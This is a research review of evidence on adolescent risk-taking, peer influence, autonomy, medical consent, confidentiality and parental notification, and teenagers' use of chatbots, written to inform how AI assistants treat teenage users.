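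The 13- to 16-year-olds who played with peers took about twice as many risks as those who played alone. Among 18- to 22-year-olds, those with peers took about 50% more, and among older adults there was no increase. According to MacLean (2014), the presence of peers in a later brain-imaging study with a similar game increased activity in reward-related brain regions, and the increase was greater in younger participants.

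These results fit the theory well, but the peers could talk freely during the 2005 game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being encouraged to take risks. The age pattern is also a problem for a company that ends its teen rules at 18, because Gardner and Steinberg found a stronger peer effect in 18- to 22-year-olds than in older adults.

Later studies found a small average effect in the same direction. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants. Being observed by peers increased adolescents' risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant only when the peers also expressed a liking for risk.

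The results varied widely between studies. The meta-analysis estimates the variance of the true effects at 0.078, or a standard deviation of about 0.28. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.16, observation would make adolescents more cautious in over a quarter of comparable settings. *Explore with Me*, for example, found that observation slightly lowered players' underlying tendency to take risks in a game where they pump up a balloon that may burst, although it didn't change the average number of pumps.

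Encouragement from peers seems to matter more than their presence alone. In *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, adolescents in a driving simulator crashed much more often when their passengers both liked risk and told them what to do.

*Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences* (Chen, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) tested 128 people aged 11 to 22 in pairs of friends. Participants chose between a sure $5 and various lotteries, sometimes while the friend watched over a video call. Being watched didn't affect younger participants' choices any differently from older participants' choices. This doesn't fully contradict the 2005 experiment, which found peer effects up to age 22, because the new study included no one older. The youngest adolescents did give the most weight to what their friend would win and were more willing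 to give up money for the friend's benefit, so some of what looks like weakness under peer pressure may be generosity.

### Comparisons with children and adults

If an imbalance that peaks in mid-adolescence causes risk-taking, teenagers should take more risks than both children and adults. *The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking* (Defoe, 2016) includes a 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and three colleagues that compared all three groups on laboratory tasks. They defined the riskier option as the one with more variable outcomes, whether or not choosing it was unwise.

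In the laboratory, adolescents took more risks than adults, by 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen adolescent would take more risk than a randomly chosen adult about 60% of the time. But adolescents and children didn't differ. Early adolescents took slightly more risks than older ones, by 0.15 standard deviations, and about as many as children. So laboratory risk-taking starts high in childhood and declines with age, with no peak in the teenage years.

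Adolescents took more risks than adults on "hot" tasks, which immediately show the player each gain or loss. This supports dual systems theory. But on tasks that offered a sure or safe option, adolescents took fewer risks than children, which the theory doesn't predict.

Outside the laboratory, teenagers still get into more trouble than children, which Defoe attributes to opportunity. For example, a 10-year-old might be willing to drive recklessly but has no car. Opportunity also helps explain why different risks peak at different ages. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* notes that binge drinking and deaths from drunk driving peak around or shortly after the start of adulthood, when access is easier. If the cause were a mid-adolescent imbalance, we would expect those peaks earlier.

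Adolescents also differ a great deal in how they respond to risk. In a card game with changing risks, adults uniformly avoided risk, while adolescents ranged from avoiding it to seeking it (van Duijvenvoorde et al., 2015).

### Being told about a risk and learning it firsthand

An assistant mostly describes risks, but much of the evidence for teenage risk-taking comes from games in which players learn the odds as they play. *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* (Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2021) compared these two ways of learning about risk. Steinberg and Chein, both proponents of dual systems theory, were on the research team. Thirty adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 30 adults aged 25 to 36 made the same 24 choices twice, once after reading the odds and once after sampling each option as often as they liked.

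The researchers expected adolescents to take more risks than adults when they learned by sampling, but found no overall age difference in either format. The clearest difference was on problems with rare outcomes in the written version. One such problem offered a choice between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, otherwise nothing. On problems of this type, adults who had read the odds chose the sure option 69% of the time, compared with 56% for adolescents. After sampling, adults chose it 39% of the time and adolescents 37%.

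Adults who read the odds behaved as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while adolescents gave it somewhat too little weight. When the rare outcome is bad, as it often is with drugs or dangerous stunts, overweighting it protects adults. In a separate task, adolescents estimated probabilities from samples as accurately as adults did, so they can judge odds when asked.

Rosenbaum and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect modest effects. They also counted any outcome with a probability of up to 20% as rare, so the finding may not extend to much rarer risks, such as a medical side effect that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

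### Does the imbalance appear in individual teenagers?

Dual systems theory describes a change within a person, which group averages can't confirm. If one teenager in ten takes many more risks for a year and the other nine don't change, the average still peaks in adolescence. Meisel, Fosco and colleagues (2019) argued in *Mind the gap* that most studies presented as tests of the imbalance between the reward and control systems had tested something else. Many showed that thrill-seeking and weak self-control each predict risky behavior, which could be true even if the gap between them didn't matter. Researchers had also used the same test, delay discounting, to measure the reward system in some studies and the control system in others, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

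Two studies published in 2021 used a method that Meisel and colleagues recommend. They followed the same people for years and sorted them into groups by how their thrill-seeking and self-control developed. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* found three groups among 1,522 young people in Zurich:

- In 7.4% of the sample, a large imbalance accompanied a mid-adolescent peak in delinquency, at about three of the seven kinds of offense in the questionnaire.
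- Another 38.7% had a slight imbalance but reported about one kind of offense throughout.
- The remaining 53.7% had no marked imbalance and reported very few offenses.

Among boys alone, the first group made up 9.9%. No group of girls followed the predicted pattern. The high-risk group already differed from the others at age 11, before the peak in delinquency. These results depend on only two questions about thrill-seeking and two about self-control, and on the participants' honesty about their offenses.

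The other, larger study, *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* (Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues, 2021), analyzed data on 7,558 Americans between the ages of 12 and 25. It tested two versions of the theory. In both, thrill-seeking is stronger than self-control in mid-adolescence. Self-control then overtakes it in one version and only catches up in the other. The study found three groups, none of which followed either pattern. In one group, 31.2% of the sample, thrill-seeking exceeded self-control at every age, although the gap narrowed. In the other two, self-control was generally at least as strong as thrill-seeking.

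The 31.2% smoked, drank and used marijuana more than the others, so an imbalance is associated with risky behavior. But they had the imbalance from age 12, and their substance use was still higher at 25. This looks more like a lasting difference between people than a phase that most teenagers pass through. The size of the group is uncertain, because whether one score exceeds the other depends partly on how the questions are worded. More people will agree that they enjoy new and exciting experiences than will agree that they often get into trouble by not thinking.

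*Expectations of Social Consequences Impact Anticipated Involvement in Health-Risk Behavior During Adolescence* describes a brain imaging study with a similar result. Some people showed no mismatch between the two brain systems, and the size of the mismatch was unrelated to how much risky behavior people remembered from their adolescence.

Strang and colleagues answered similar objections in 2013. They agreed that researchers had seldom used the theory to predict real-world behavior, but wrote that "untested is not the same as inaccurate." They also argued that brain studies were too small to settle the matter. Even if brain activity and behavior were strongly correlated, at 0.5, a study would need 60 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, and most had fewer than 40 per age group. This is a good reason to discount a null result from a small imaging study, but it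 doesn't apply to the two studies from 2021, which were large and measured behavior. Defenders of the theory can still reply that a few survey questions are a poor substitute for measuring two brain systems, and both 2021 research teams acknowledge that their measures were limited.

Strang and colleagues also complained that their critics offered no alternative. *Adolescents' own views on their risk behaviors* (Defoe, Rap and Romer, 2022) has since described one, the Lifespan Wisdom Model, in which thrill-seeking helps young people gain the experience they need to make good decisions later. It becomes dangerous mainly for those who also have weak impulse control. The Zurich results fit this model better than they fit a universal imbalance. This matters for a company that writes rules by age, because an imbalance in nearly every 15-year-old would support a rule for all of them, but if fewer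 than one in ten has it in a harmful form, age is a poor way to identify those who do.

### Are teenagers more easily swayed by advice?

Rules that protect minors from a chatbot's encouragement often assume that teenagers are more suggestible than adults. *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (Haddad, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) tested how both groups respond to advice. Forty adolescents aged 11 to 18 and 28 adults aged 20 to 38 bet on a computerized wheel. In the high-risk gambles, they chose between a 10% chance of 900 points and a 90% chance of 100 points. Both options were worth 90 points on average, so neither choice was a mistake.

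Participants made some choices in private. For others, they saw photographs of three supposed players of their own age and sex, who either watched them choose or advised them to take one of the options. The players didn't exist, and the researchers excluded four adults who had realized this, which left 24.

| Condition in the high-risk gambles | Adolescents choosing the 10% chance | Adults choosing the 10% chance | Difference in standard deviations |
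|---|---|---|---|
| In private | 40% | 26% | Not statistically significant |
| Watched by peers | 46% | 16% | 0.95, adolescents riskier |
| Advised to take the risk | 73% | 91% | 0.68, adults riskier |
| Advised to play safe | 31% | 9% | 0.90, adolescents riskier |

Peers' advice changed the adults' choices about twice as much as the adolescents'. Compared with choosing in private, adolescents made risky choices 33 percentage points more often after risky advice and 9 points less often after safe advice. For adults, the changes were 65 and 17 points. When peers only watched, the age difference was large because the adults became more cautious, while the adolescents' behavior barely changed.

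These effects are large, but the experiment was small and may exaggerate the contrast. The researchers could question the adults about the deception right away, but fewer than half of the adolescents returned for a follow-up session. Some adolescents may have known that the advice was fake, which would have made them less likely to follow it. When the stakes were lower, in gambles with a 30% or 70% chance of winning, advice affected both groups by similar amounts.

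Still, adolescents weren't clearly more responsive to advice than adults in any of the gambles. A company therefore can't use this experiment to justify a rule for teenagers on the grounds that they are more suggestible. It would need evidence that teenagers are more easily swayed than adults by the kind of advice an assistant gives.

### What kind of situation is a conversation with an assistant?

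None of these experiments included an AI assistant, which differs from the friends and same-age strangers they did include. Studies of adolescents using chatbots provide more direct evidence. The risk experiments can still suggest which conversations deserve the most concern, because conversations differ in the features that affected risk-taking in the laboratory.

The first case is a 16-year-old who asks on a Sunday afternoon how dangerous it is to mix alcohol with energy drinks. Nobody is watching, no reward is at stake, and the user has time to think. Dual systems theory gives little reason to expect a worse decision here than an adult would make. Rosenbaum and colleagues' finding is the most relevant, because the assistant would be describing a risk in words and numbers. If it holds, the teenager may give less weight than an adult would to a description of a rare but serious harm. This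 would be a reason to explain the harm more concretely, though the study didn't test whether doing so helps. The finding doesn't support withholding the facts. It also applies only weakly here, because it comes from 30 adolescents playing for points. The user may also act on the answer later, at a party, where the decision will no longer be a cold one.

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to the assistant at one in the morning after a breakup, desperate and unable to sleep. This is a hot situation, but the laboratory studies created theirs with prizes, quick feedback and peers, and none of them tested people who were distressed. Applying their results to despair is mostly guesswork. Teenagers' somewhat weaker average self-control may well matter here, but these experiments can't show how much. Safe advice had a small effect in the study by Haddad and colleagues, but it came from supposed strangers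 and concerned a bet, so the result is at most weak evidence that simply telling a teenager to call a helpline won't be very persuasive. The case for special care in such conversations has to come from research on distressed adolescents and from how serious the possible harm is.

In the third case, three 15-year-olds sharing a phone ask for the best way onto the roof of a shopping center so they can film a stunt. This case is the closest to the experiments because the friends are together, they are keen on the risk, and the reward is immediate. The meta-analysis of peer observation found a significant effect when peers favored the risk. An assistant that replied with enthusiasm and climbing tips would act much like the passengers in *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, who liked risk and gave directions. Researchers would still need to test whether encouragement from software works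 like encouragement from a friend.

Even in this case, the evidence doesn't support a rule that ends at 18. Gardner and Steinberg found peer effects in 18- to 22-year-olds, and in the wheel experiment, risky advice influenced adults more than adolescents. Both findings are reasons not to encourage a dangerous stunt by a user of any age. The assistant also can't usually tell who is in the room. An account's age band covers only the person who opened it, so a group of 15-year-olds may be using a 19-year-old's phone. Wording such as "we" or "my friends are filming" may be a better sign of danger than the account's birth date.

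## How much autonomy and privacy do adolescents need, and what can they decide competently?

An assistant limits a teenager's autonomy when it refuses a request, and their privacy when it alerts a parent to a conversation. Doing so can prevent harm, but it can also make the teenager less willing to ask for help next time. Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in families, schools and clinics.

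### Supporting autonomy doesn't mean leaving teenagers alone

According to self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, people do well when they feel competent, connected to others and autonomous. Autonomy in this sense means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts. *Topical Review*, an article about adolescents with chronic pain, contrasts it with acting because one feels obliged or coerced. A 15-year-old who follows a doctor's advice because it makes sense to her is acting autonomously. Parents who ignore their 15-year-old's eating disorder give her plenty of independence but don't support her autonomy.

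*Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) describes how parents support autonomy by considering the child's point of view, involving the child in age-appropriate decisions, explaining the reasons for rules, and encouraging the child to express opinions. Parents can do all this and still set firm limits. According to the theory behind the paper, they should avoid psychological control, which means using guilt, threats, harsh punishment or the withdrawal of love to change how a child acts, thinks or feels.

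In a meta-analysis covering 126,423 people, parents' autonomy support had a correlation of 0.30 with children's well-being, and parents' psychological control had a correlation of 0.26 with anxiety, depression and other signs of ill-being. When the analysis accounted for both kinds of parenting together, the correlations fell only to 0.26 and 0.20, so autonomy support is more than the absence of control. The pattern held across world regions, cultures and stages of childhood.

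A correlation of 0.30 is modest. If both measures follow bell curves, about 60% of children who get more autonomy support than average also have above-average well-being, compared with 40% of the other children. Well-being could also affect autonomy support, because parents may give more freedom to children who are already doing well.

Studies that follow families over time make that explanation less likely, though they don't rule it out. *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting* found that mothers' controlling behavior consistently predicted adolescents' depressive symptoms from ages 13 to 17. In *Universal ingredients to parenting teens*, Bülow, Neubauer and colleagues (2022) collected daily reports from 159 Dutch parents and their children for 100 days and concluded that warmth and autonomy support improve well-being in most families. A bad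 day at school could still cause both a teenager's low mood and an argument at home that evening.

An assistant isn't a parent, so research on autonomy support from teachers and friends matters too. Bureau, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Pathways to Student Motivation*, pooled 144 studies of more than 79,000 students and found that autonomy support from teachers predicted students' motivation more strongly than support from parents. But *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting* describes another study in which adolescents whose parents supported their autonomy had fewer depressive symptoms over time, while support from best friends made no significant difference. The case for an assistant giving choices and reasons is strongest when it helps with homework, because its role is then similar to a teacher's. It is much less certain that the same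 style from an assistant would protect anyone's mental health.

### Why controlling rules can backfire

Reactance is the urge to resist a rule or message because it feels like an attempt to control you. People who experience it may break the rule, want what it forbids more than before, or stop listening to whoever made the rule. Bradshaw and colleagues also note that psychologically controlling tactics can lead to anger, defiance or even aggression in children.

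Bryan, Yeager and Hinojosa tested a way around this problem in a field experiment, *A values-alignment intervention protects adolescents from the effects of food marketing* (2019). They randomly assigned eighth graders at a Texas middle school to read either ordinary advice on healthy eating or an exposé of how food companies manipulate people into buying junk food. The exposé treated the students as people who could see through manipulation and presented turning down junk food as a way to resist adults' control. Over the next three months, boys who read it bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks in the school cafeteria than boys in the comparison group. Girls' purchases didn't clearly differ between the groups.

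The experiment shows that wording can change what some teenagers do for months. However, it's unclear how much of the effect came from respect for their autonomy, because the exposé also gave them new facts and a reason to be angry. The experiment also took place in a single school and didn't involve refusing the students anything.

Still, reactance is a reason for an assistant to be careful about how it refuses. If it tells the 14-year-old who wants a strict diet, "You're too young for that," the user may try to get around the restriction, perhaps by claiming to be 19. The assistant can instead explain that a growing body needs more energy than such a diet provides, which gives the user a reason to accept the limit.

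### Can adolescents make medical decisions?

To make a medical decision competently, a person must understand the information, see how it applies to their own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. In a 1982 study, Weithorn and Campbell tested these abilities in 96 people aged 9 to 21 with hypothetical treatment decisions. One question, quoted in *Child's assent in research*, was what happens if a person who takes insulin misses an injection. The 14-year-olds did about as well as adults. The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, but Weithorn and Campbell concluded that even they could take a meaningful part in decisions about their own care.

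Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, discuss a later study in which researchers interviewed 161 pediatric patients about real decisions. The structured interview covered the same four abilities, and the researchers compared the scores with experts' judgments of whether each child was competent to decide about taking part in medical research. Children aged 11.2 and over were generally competent, and children aged 9.6 and under weren't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, riskier or more complex decisions didn't seem to require an older child.

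These ages are well below 16, the age at which general reasoning levels off, mainly because the two kinds of study measure different things. An 11-year-old can reason well enough to make a particular decision and still reason less well than they will at 16. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that where to set the threshold for competence is a value judgment.

The interview results also apply most directly to decisions about joining a study, which usually leave time to think and to talk with parents. Treatment decisions can involve pain, fear and time pressure. According to *Involvement and Autonomy of Minors in Medical Settings*, no study had checked the treatment version of the interview in children against an independent standard. Some critics say such interviews measure reasoning but largely ignore emotions and values. For example, a 12-year-old might reason flawlessly from a wish to look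 like everyone else but regret the decision at 20.

Hein and colleagues propose that both the child and the parents consent from age 12 until the age of majority. According to *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*, Dutch law on medical treatment has a similar arrangement for competent children aged 12 to 15 and treats patients as adults from 16.

### Rules that assess the person and the decision

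In England, a child under 16 can consent to a medical treatment if the child has enough understanding and intelligence to fully understand what the doctor proposes. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, established this rule, known as the Gillick test, in 1985. It did so when it rejected a challenge by Victoria Gillick, a mother, to government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents.

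The judges set further conditions for contraception. The doctor should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents or let the doctor tell them. The doctor must also believe that she is likely to have sex anyway, that her health will probably suffer without contraceptive advice or treatment, and that providing it without her parents' consent is in her best interests.

Some US states have a similar rule, the mature minor doctrine. It lets minors consent to a proposed treatment without consulting their parents if they are intelligent and mature enough to understand its nature and consequences (Jones and Boonstra, *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors*, 2004). Under either rule, the same 14-year-old may be competent to consent to antibiotics but not to an operation with lifelong effects.

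Courts have disagreed about how individual an assessment of competence should be. *The Requirement for Trans and Gender Diverse Youth to Seek Court Approval* compares two cases about treatment for gender dysphoria. In *Re Karsen*, Australia's Family Court considered evidence about one 16-year-old's understanding and found the teenager not competent to consent to hormones. In *Bell*, England's High Court found that minors in general were unlikely to understand the long-term issues well enough. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2021 and left the judgment to doctors and their patients.

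Individual assessment avoids treating a capable 15-year-old like an 8-year-old, but its accuracy depends on the assessor. Hein and colleagues cite research in which doctors and researchers tended to judge a child competent when they agreed with the child's decision. Unstructured judgments of competence have also been unreliable. An assistant that tried to apply the Gillick test would have even less information, because it sees only what the user types.

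An assistant doesn't need to establish that a user is competent before it explains a treatment. Under the Gillick test, competence depends on whether the patient understands the proposed treatment, and patients can't understand a treatment that nobody has explained to them. Hein and colleagues suggest that good information may enable children to decide competently about serious matters. Withholding medical facts from a 14-year-old on the grounds that 14-year-olds can't make medical decisions would therefore make that teenager less able to decide.

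### What happens when teenagers expect their parents to find out?

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomized trial with 562 students at three California high schools. Each student listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor, then answered an anonymous questionnaire. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% of students said they would be willing to return. This rose to 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions and 72% when the promise was unconditional. A promise of either kind also raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to 46.5%.

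Mentioning exceptions therefore has a drawback. A promise with exceptions may still be better than no promise, but the nine-point difference is uncertain: with groups of this size, the rough 95% confidence interval is -1 to 19 points.

Requiring clinics to tell parents about one service can deter teenagers from using others. *Effect of mandatory parental notification* (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin, asking what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents about prescription contraceptives. 59% said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or would delay testing or treatment for HIV or other sexually transmitted infections. 11% said they would delay or give up testing or treatment for infections, even though the survey made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives.

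A later survey of 1,526 girls, reported by MDedge, asked a similar question. About 1% said their only response would be to stop having sex, while 18% said they would have sex using no contraception or unreliable methods. Most said they would keep using the clinic or buy contraceptives such as condoms elsewhere. In a digest for the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organization, MacLean adds that most girls whose parents already knew they went to the clinic expected to keep getting contraceptives there, but most other girls did not. A notification rule would change little for girls whose parents already knew about their visits.

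People don't always do what they say they would, but evidence from two actual rule changes is consistent with what they said. Jones and Boonstra report that Connecticut began letting minors consent to HIV tests in October 1992. Over the next year, tests among minors rose by 104%, while testing among 18- to 22-year-olds fell. In 1998, McHenry County, Illinois, began requiring parental consent for prescription contraception at its only public health clinic. The share of births to women under 19 then rose there and fell in similar counties nearby. The Illinois evidence is weaker because many other things can change one county's births over two years.

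Confidentiality also affects whether teenagers report suicidal thoughts. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8% would report such thoughts to researchers who promised confidentiality, but only 1% would if the researchers were going to tell their parents.

From July 2024, Idaho law required a parent's consent for almost any health care for minors, including help from the state's suicide hotline, except to prevent death or "imminent, irreparable physical injury". More than 1,500 people aged 5 to 17 contacted the hotline in the following year, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s parental consent law impedes 988 suicide crisis hotline access* (2025). If a caller's situation didn't meet the law's definition of an emergency, staff asked for a parent's permission to continue. "In most situations,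 the minor hangs up," the hotline's director said. Staff also couldn't offer a next-day follow-up call to teenagers who were suicidal but had no plan or means.

In Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho parental consent law creates barriers for minors seeking crisis hotline help* (2025), the director described a best case in which the caller's mother is upstairs and joins the call. Nobody knows what happened to the callers who hung up, or how many teenagers never called because they thought they weren't allowed to. In March 2026, Idaho changed the law so that the hotline can provide immediate crisis help and some follow-up without a parent's consent, as Holland & Hart's *Changes to Idaho's Minor Consent Law* (2026) explains.

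### Do parents learn more by monitoring or by being told?

In two samples of Swedish adolescents, the psychologists Stattin and Kerr found that what teenagers chose to tell their parents was a stronger predictor of how much the parents knew than the parents' own efforts to find out (recounted in Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues, 2025, *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*). Researchers had long believed that parents who monitored teenagers closely kept them out of trouble, but Stattin and Kerr pointed out in 2000 that nearly all the supporting studies had measured what parents knew, not what they did to learn it.

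*The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* reports a similar result from a newer group of Swedish teenagers. Those who voluntarily told their parents more had fewer mental health problems and engaged in less risky behavior, and parents' rules helped prevent crime. Questioning by parents had no such benefit and could make things worse, especially in families with poor relationships. Parents often overestimated how much they knew.

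Teenagers who have nothing to hide may simply find it easier to tell their parents things. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* tracked changes within the same families to examine this. When a teenager began telling parents more, delinquency later fell, but the teenager also began telling them more when delinquency fell. The article notes that an earlier study found neither effect.

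Aks and colleagues accept that parents learn most from what teenagers tell them, but still defend monitoring because a teenager who knows that a parent could check a phone's location may avoid trouble even if the parent never looks. The researchers found three studies that tested how much of monitoring's effect depends on what parents learn. Where this share could be calculated, it ranged from 6% to 34%, so most of the effect had other causes.

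But those percentages leave out some contrary results. In the largest of the three studies, with 3,998 high school students, teenagers whose parents monitored them more closely tended to use slightly more drugs or alcohol, after controlling for parents' knowledge. Parents may monitor more closely when they already suspect a problem, which would make monitoring look harmful, but we can't tell from these data whether monitoring protects teenagers.

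The point about location checks also applies to chatbot alerts. A teenager who knows that a chatbot may alert a parent could avoid dangerous behavior, which would make the teenager safer. But the teenager could also just avoid mentioning the behavior to the chatbot, and the parent would then lose a possible warning.

### The case for telling parents

Parents can lock away medicines, drive a teenager to a hospital and sit with them through the night, which an assistant or a hotline can't do. If a 15-year-old tells only a chatbot about a plan to overdose, nobody who could take these steps knows they are needed. Secrecy can also deepen a teenager's isolation, because someone who can talk about despair only with software still has to act as if nothing were wrong around their family.

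Teenagers can also be wrong about how their parents would react. Dailyfly describes an Idaho teenager named Woods who was too afraid to tell his parents he was struggling. After learning about his call to the hotline, his parents got him a therapist right away. Woods now opposes the consent law, partly because he knows others whose parents don't believe in mental health care.

Some teenagers think their parents should watch them more closely. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?*, a survey of 519 people aged 12 to 17, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought so, depending on the area of life. These teenagers told their parents less and took more risks than those who were satisfied. So a teenager who keeps secrets does not always want to be left alone.

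Advocates of parental involvement also argue on moral grounds that confidential services undermine parents' authority and family values. Surveys can't refute that argument, but they can test the prediction that mandatory notification would bring families closer, and the results are mixed. Jones and Boonstra cite studies from the late 1970s in which 9% to 18% of girls would have kept using a clinic even if their parents found out. Some of those families might have talked more as a result. But in another study, mothers' awareness of their daughters' clinic visits rose over 15 months, while the share of girls who usually talked with them about sex and birth control stayed at 37% to 39%.

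Abuse is a reason to break a teenager's confidence, but often the person told should not be a parent. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues warn that revealing a teenager's suicidal thoughts can increase the danger when problems at home have caused the distress. Idaho's original law had a similar problem, because health workers needed a parent's consent to examine a minor after a sexual assault, even if that parent was the suspect.

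### When should someone else be told?

The study of suicidal thoughts suggests that, out of 1,000 teenagers, about 80 would disclose such thoughts if promised confidentiality, compared with 10 if their parents would be told. To do as much good overall, always telling parents would have to help each of those 10 about eight times as much as confidential support would help each of the 80. It could easily help that much when a teenager is about to take an overdose and a parent is in the next room, but probably not when a teenager sometimes wishes not to exist and has no plan. The estimate is crude because the 10 may have kinder parents or be in more danger than the other 70, and nobody has shown that teenagers respond to a chatbot as they do to a researcher.

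This supports telling a third party without the teenager's agreement when the teenager's life or health is in serious and fairly immediate danger and the third party can do something about it. It doesn't support reporting every mention of sadness, sex or drugs. The threshold should be lower than Idaho's original one, which prevented staff from calling a suicidal teenager back the next day.

The right person to tell depends on where the danger comes from. A parent is usually the best choice for an overdose at home, but if a teenager says that a parent is violent, alerting that parent could lead to another beating. Emergency services, a child protection agency or another trusted adult would be safer. A company that automatically alerts whichever parent linked the account, as in ChatGPT's teen version, could alert the violent parent unless it first checks the conversation for signs of abuse.

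Teenagers should also know the exceptions to confidentiality before they confide in anyone. The California trial suggests that telling them will discourage some from confiding, but promising complete secrecy would be a lie if the company sends alerts. Clear, narrow exceptions may discourage fewer teenagers than vague ones, since some girls in the Wisconsin survey were put off even by a notification rule that didn't apply to the service they needed.

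When a situation isn't serious enough to trigger an alert, an assistant can help a teenager decide whether to tell a parent, and how. A 16-year-old who is afraid to tell her mother about a pregnancy test might want help with the first sentence, or might prefer to tell an aunt or a school nurse first. This is close to what the Gillick judges asked of doctors, who should encourage a girl to involve her parents but may treat her if she refuses. It also fits the Swedish findings that parents mostly learn what their children choose to tell them.

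None of this research establishes an age at which parents should stop receiving alerts. Jones and Boonstra report that about two-thirds of girls under 15 at family planning clinics had parents who knew about the visit, compared with roughly half of 17-year-olds. A company could reasonably involve parents sooner for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old, but the decision would rest mostly on a judgment about how much privacy an older teenager deserves. In the Wisconsin survey, 56% of the 17-year-olds still said they would avoid or delay some care if the clinic told their parents.

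## What happens when adolescents use chatbots?

Most American teenagers now use chatbots, and a sizable minority have turned to one when upset. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17, 64% said they use chatbots and about three in ten said they do so daily (HispanicAd, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 2025).

For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of the respondents, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among these users, 25.0% found the advice very helpful and 66.7% found it somewhat helpful. Most of them (63.3%) had told nobody that they did this, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. A company that alerts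 a parent would therefore often reveal a habit the teenager has kept private.

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey by much the same team. In February and March 2025, a smaller share of 12- to 21-year-olds, 13.1%, had asked generative AI for such advice. But 65.5% of those users asked at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in November. Monthly users went from about 8.6% to 8.2% of all young people, so the growth seems to have come from people who ask less than monthly. The two surveys also worded the question differently, which may explain part of the change.

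A 2025 survey of more than 1,000 US minors aged 9 to 17 by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn found that 29% had used chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic and 30% for help after something scary or confusing, according to Education Week (2026).

The RAND surveys by McBain and colleagues include people up to age 21, which allows a rare comparison between minors and young adults. Young adults were more likely than minors to use chatbots for mental health advice, and 24.1% of them did so in the later survey. That survey found no significant age differences in how helpful users found the advice or whether they told anyone. But only 23 of the users were aged 12 to 14, so the survey could easily have missed a large difference.

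### What young people type

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analyzed what 3,363 users aged 17 and under typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The data came from a monitoring app that parents had installed on their children's devices, so it didn't depend, as surveys do, on what teenagers remember and are willing to admit. A language model labeled everything a user typed into one app on one day, and the researchers checked the model against human coders.

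On 62% of these days, the user used the app as a tool, for example to solve a math problem. Violence and sexual roleplay each appeared on 15% of days. Requests for support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness appeared on only 3% of days, although 12.4% of users made at least one.

Sexual roleplay, one of the uses that worry parents, was more common among younger users. It appeared on 11% to 19% of days among those under 12, depending on age. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, sexual and romantic roleplay each appeared on 2% to 8% of days, and tool use on 80%.

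The violence label includes a punch or a slap in a made-up story, so the 15% of days with that label didn't necessarily involve a threat. The age pattern may partly reflect which families monitor their children. Parents may buy the app for a 10-year-old who has already got into trouble, while a 17-year-old can avoid it by using a friend's phone. Some recorded ages are clearly wrong, since eight users were listed as one year old. The researchers couldn't see the chatbots' replies, so they don't know whether the user or the chatbot steered a conversation toward sex or violence.

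### Warm and transparent styles

OpenAI's teen rules forbid the model to imply that it has feelings. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how children and parents react to a chatbot that follows a similar rule. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates.

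In the relational version, the chatbot replies warmly and in the first person, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, its replies are kind but more informational, and state that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both versions encourage the student to talk to the group.

Of the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but most still preferred the relational chatbot (53.4%, with 28.8% preferring the transparent one and 17.8% liking both equally). These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither, compared with about 35 who preferred the transparent one.

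| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
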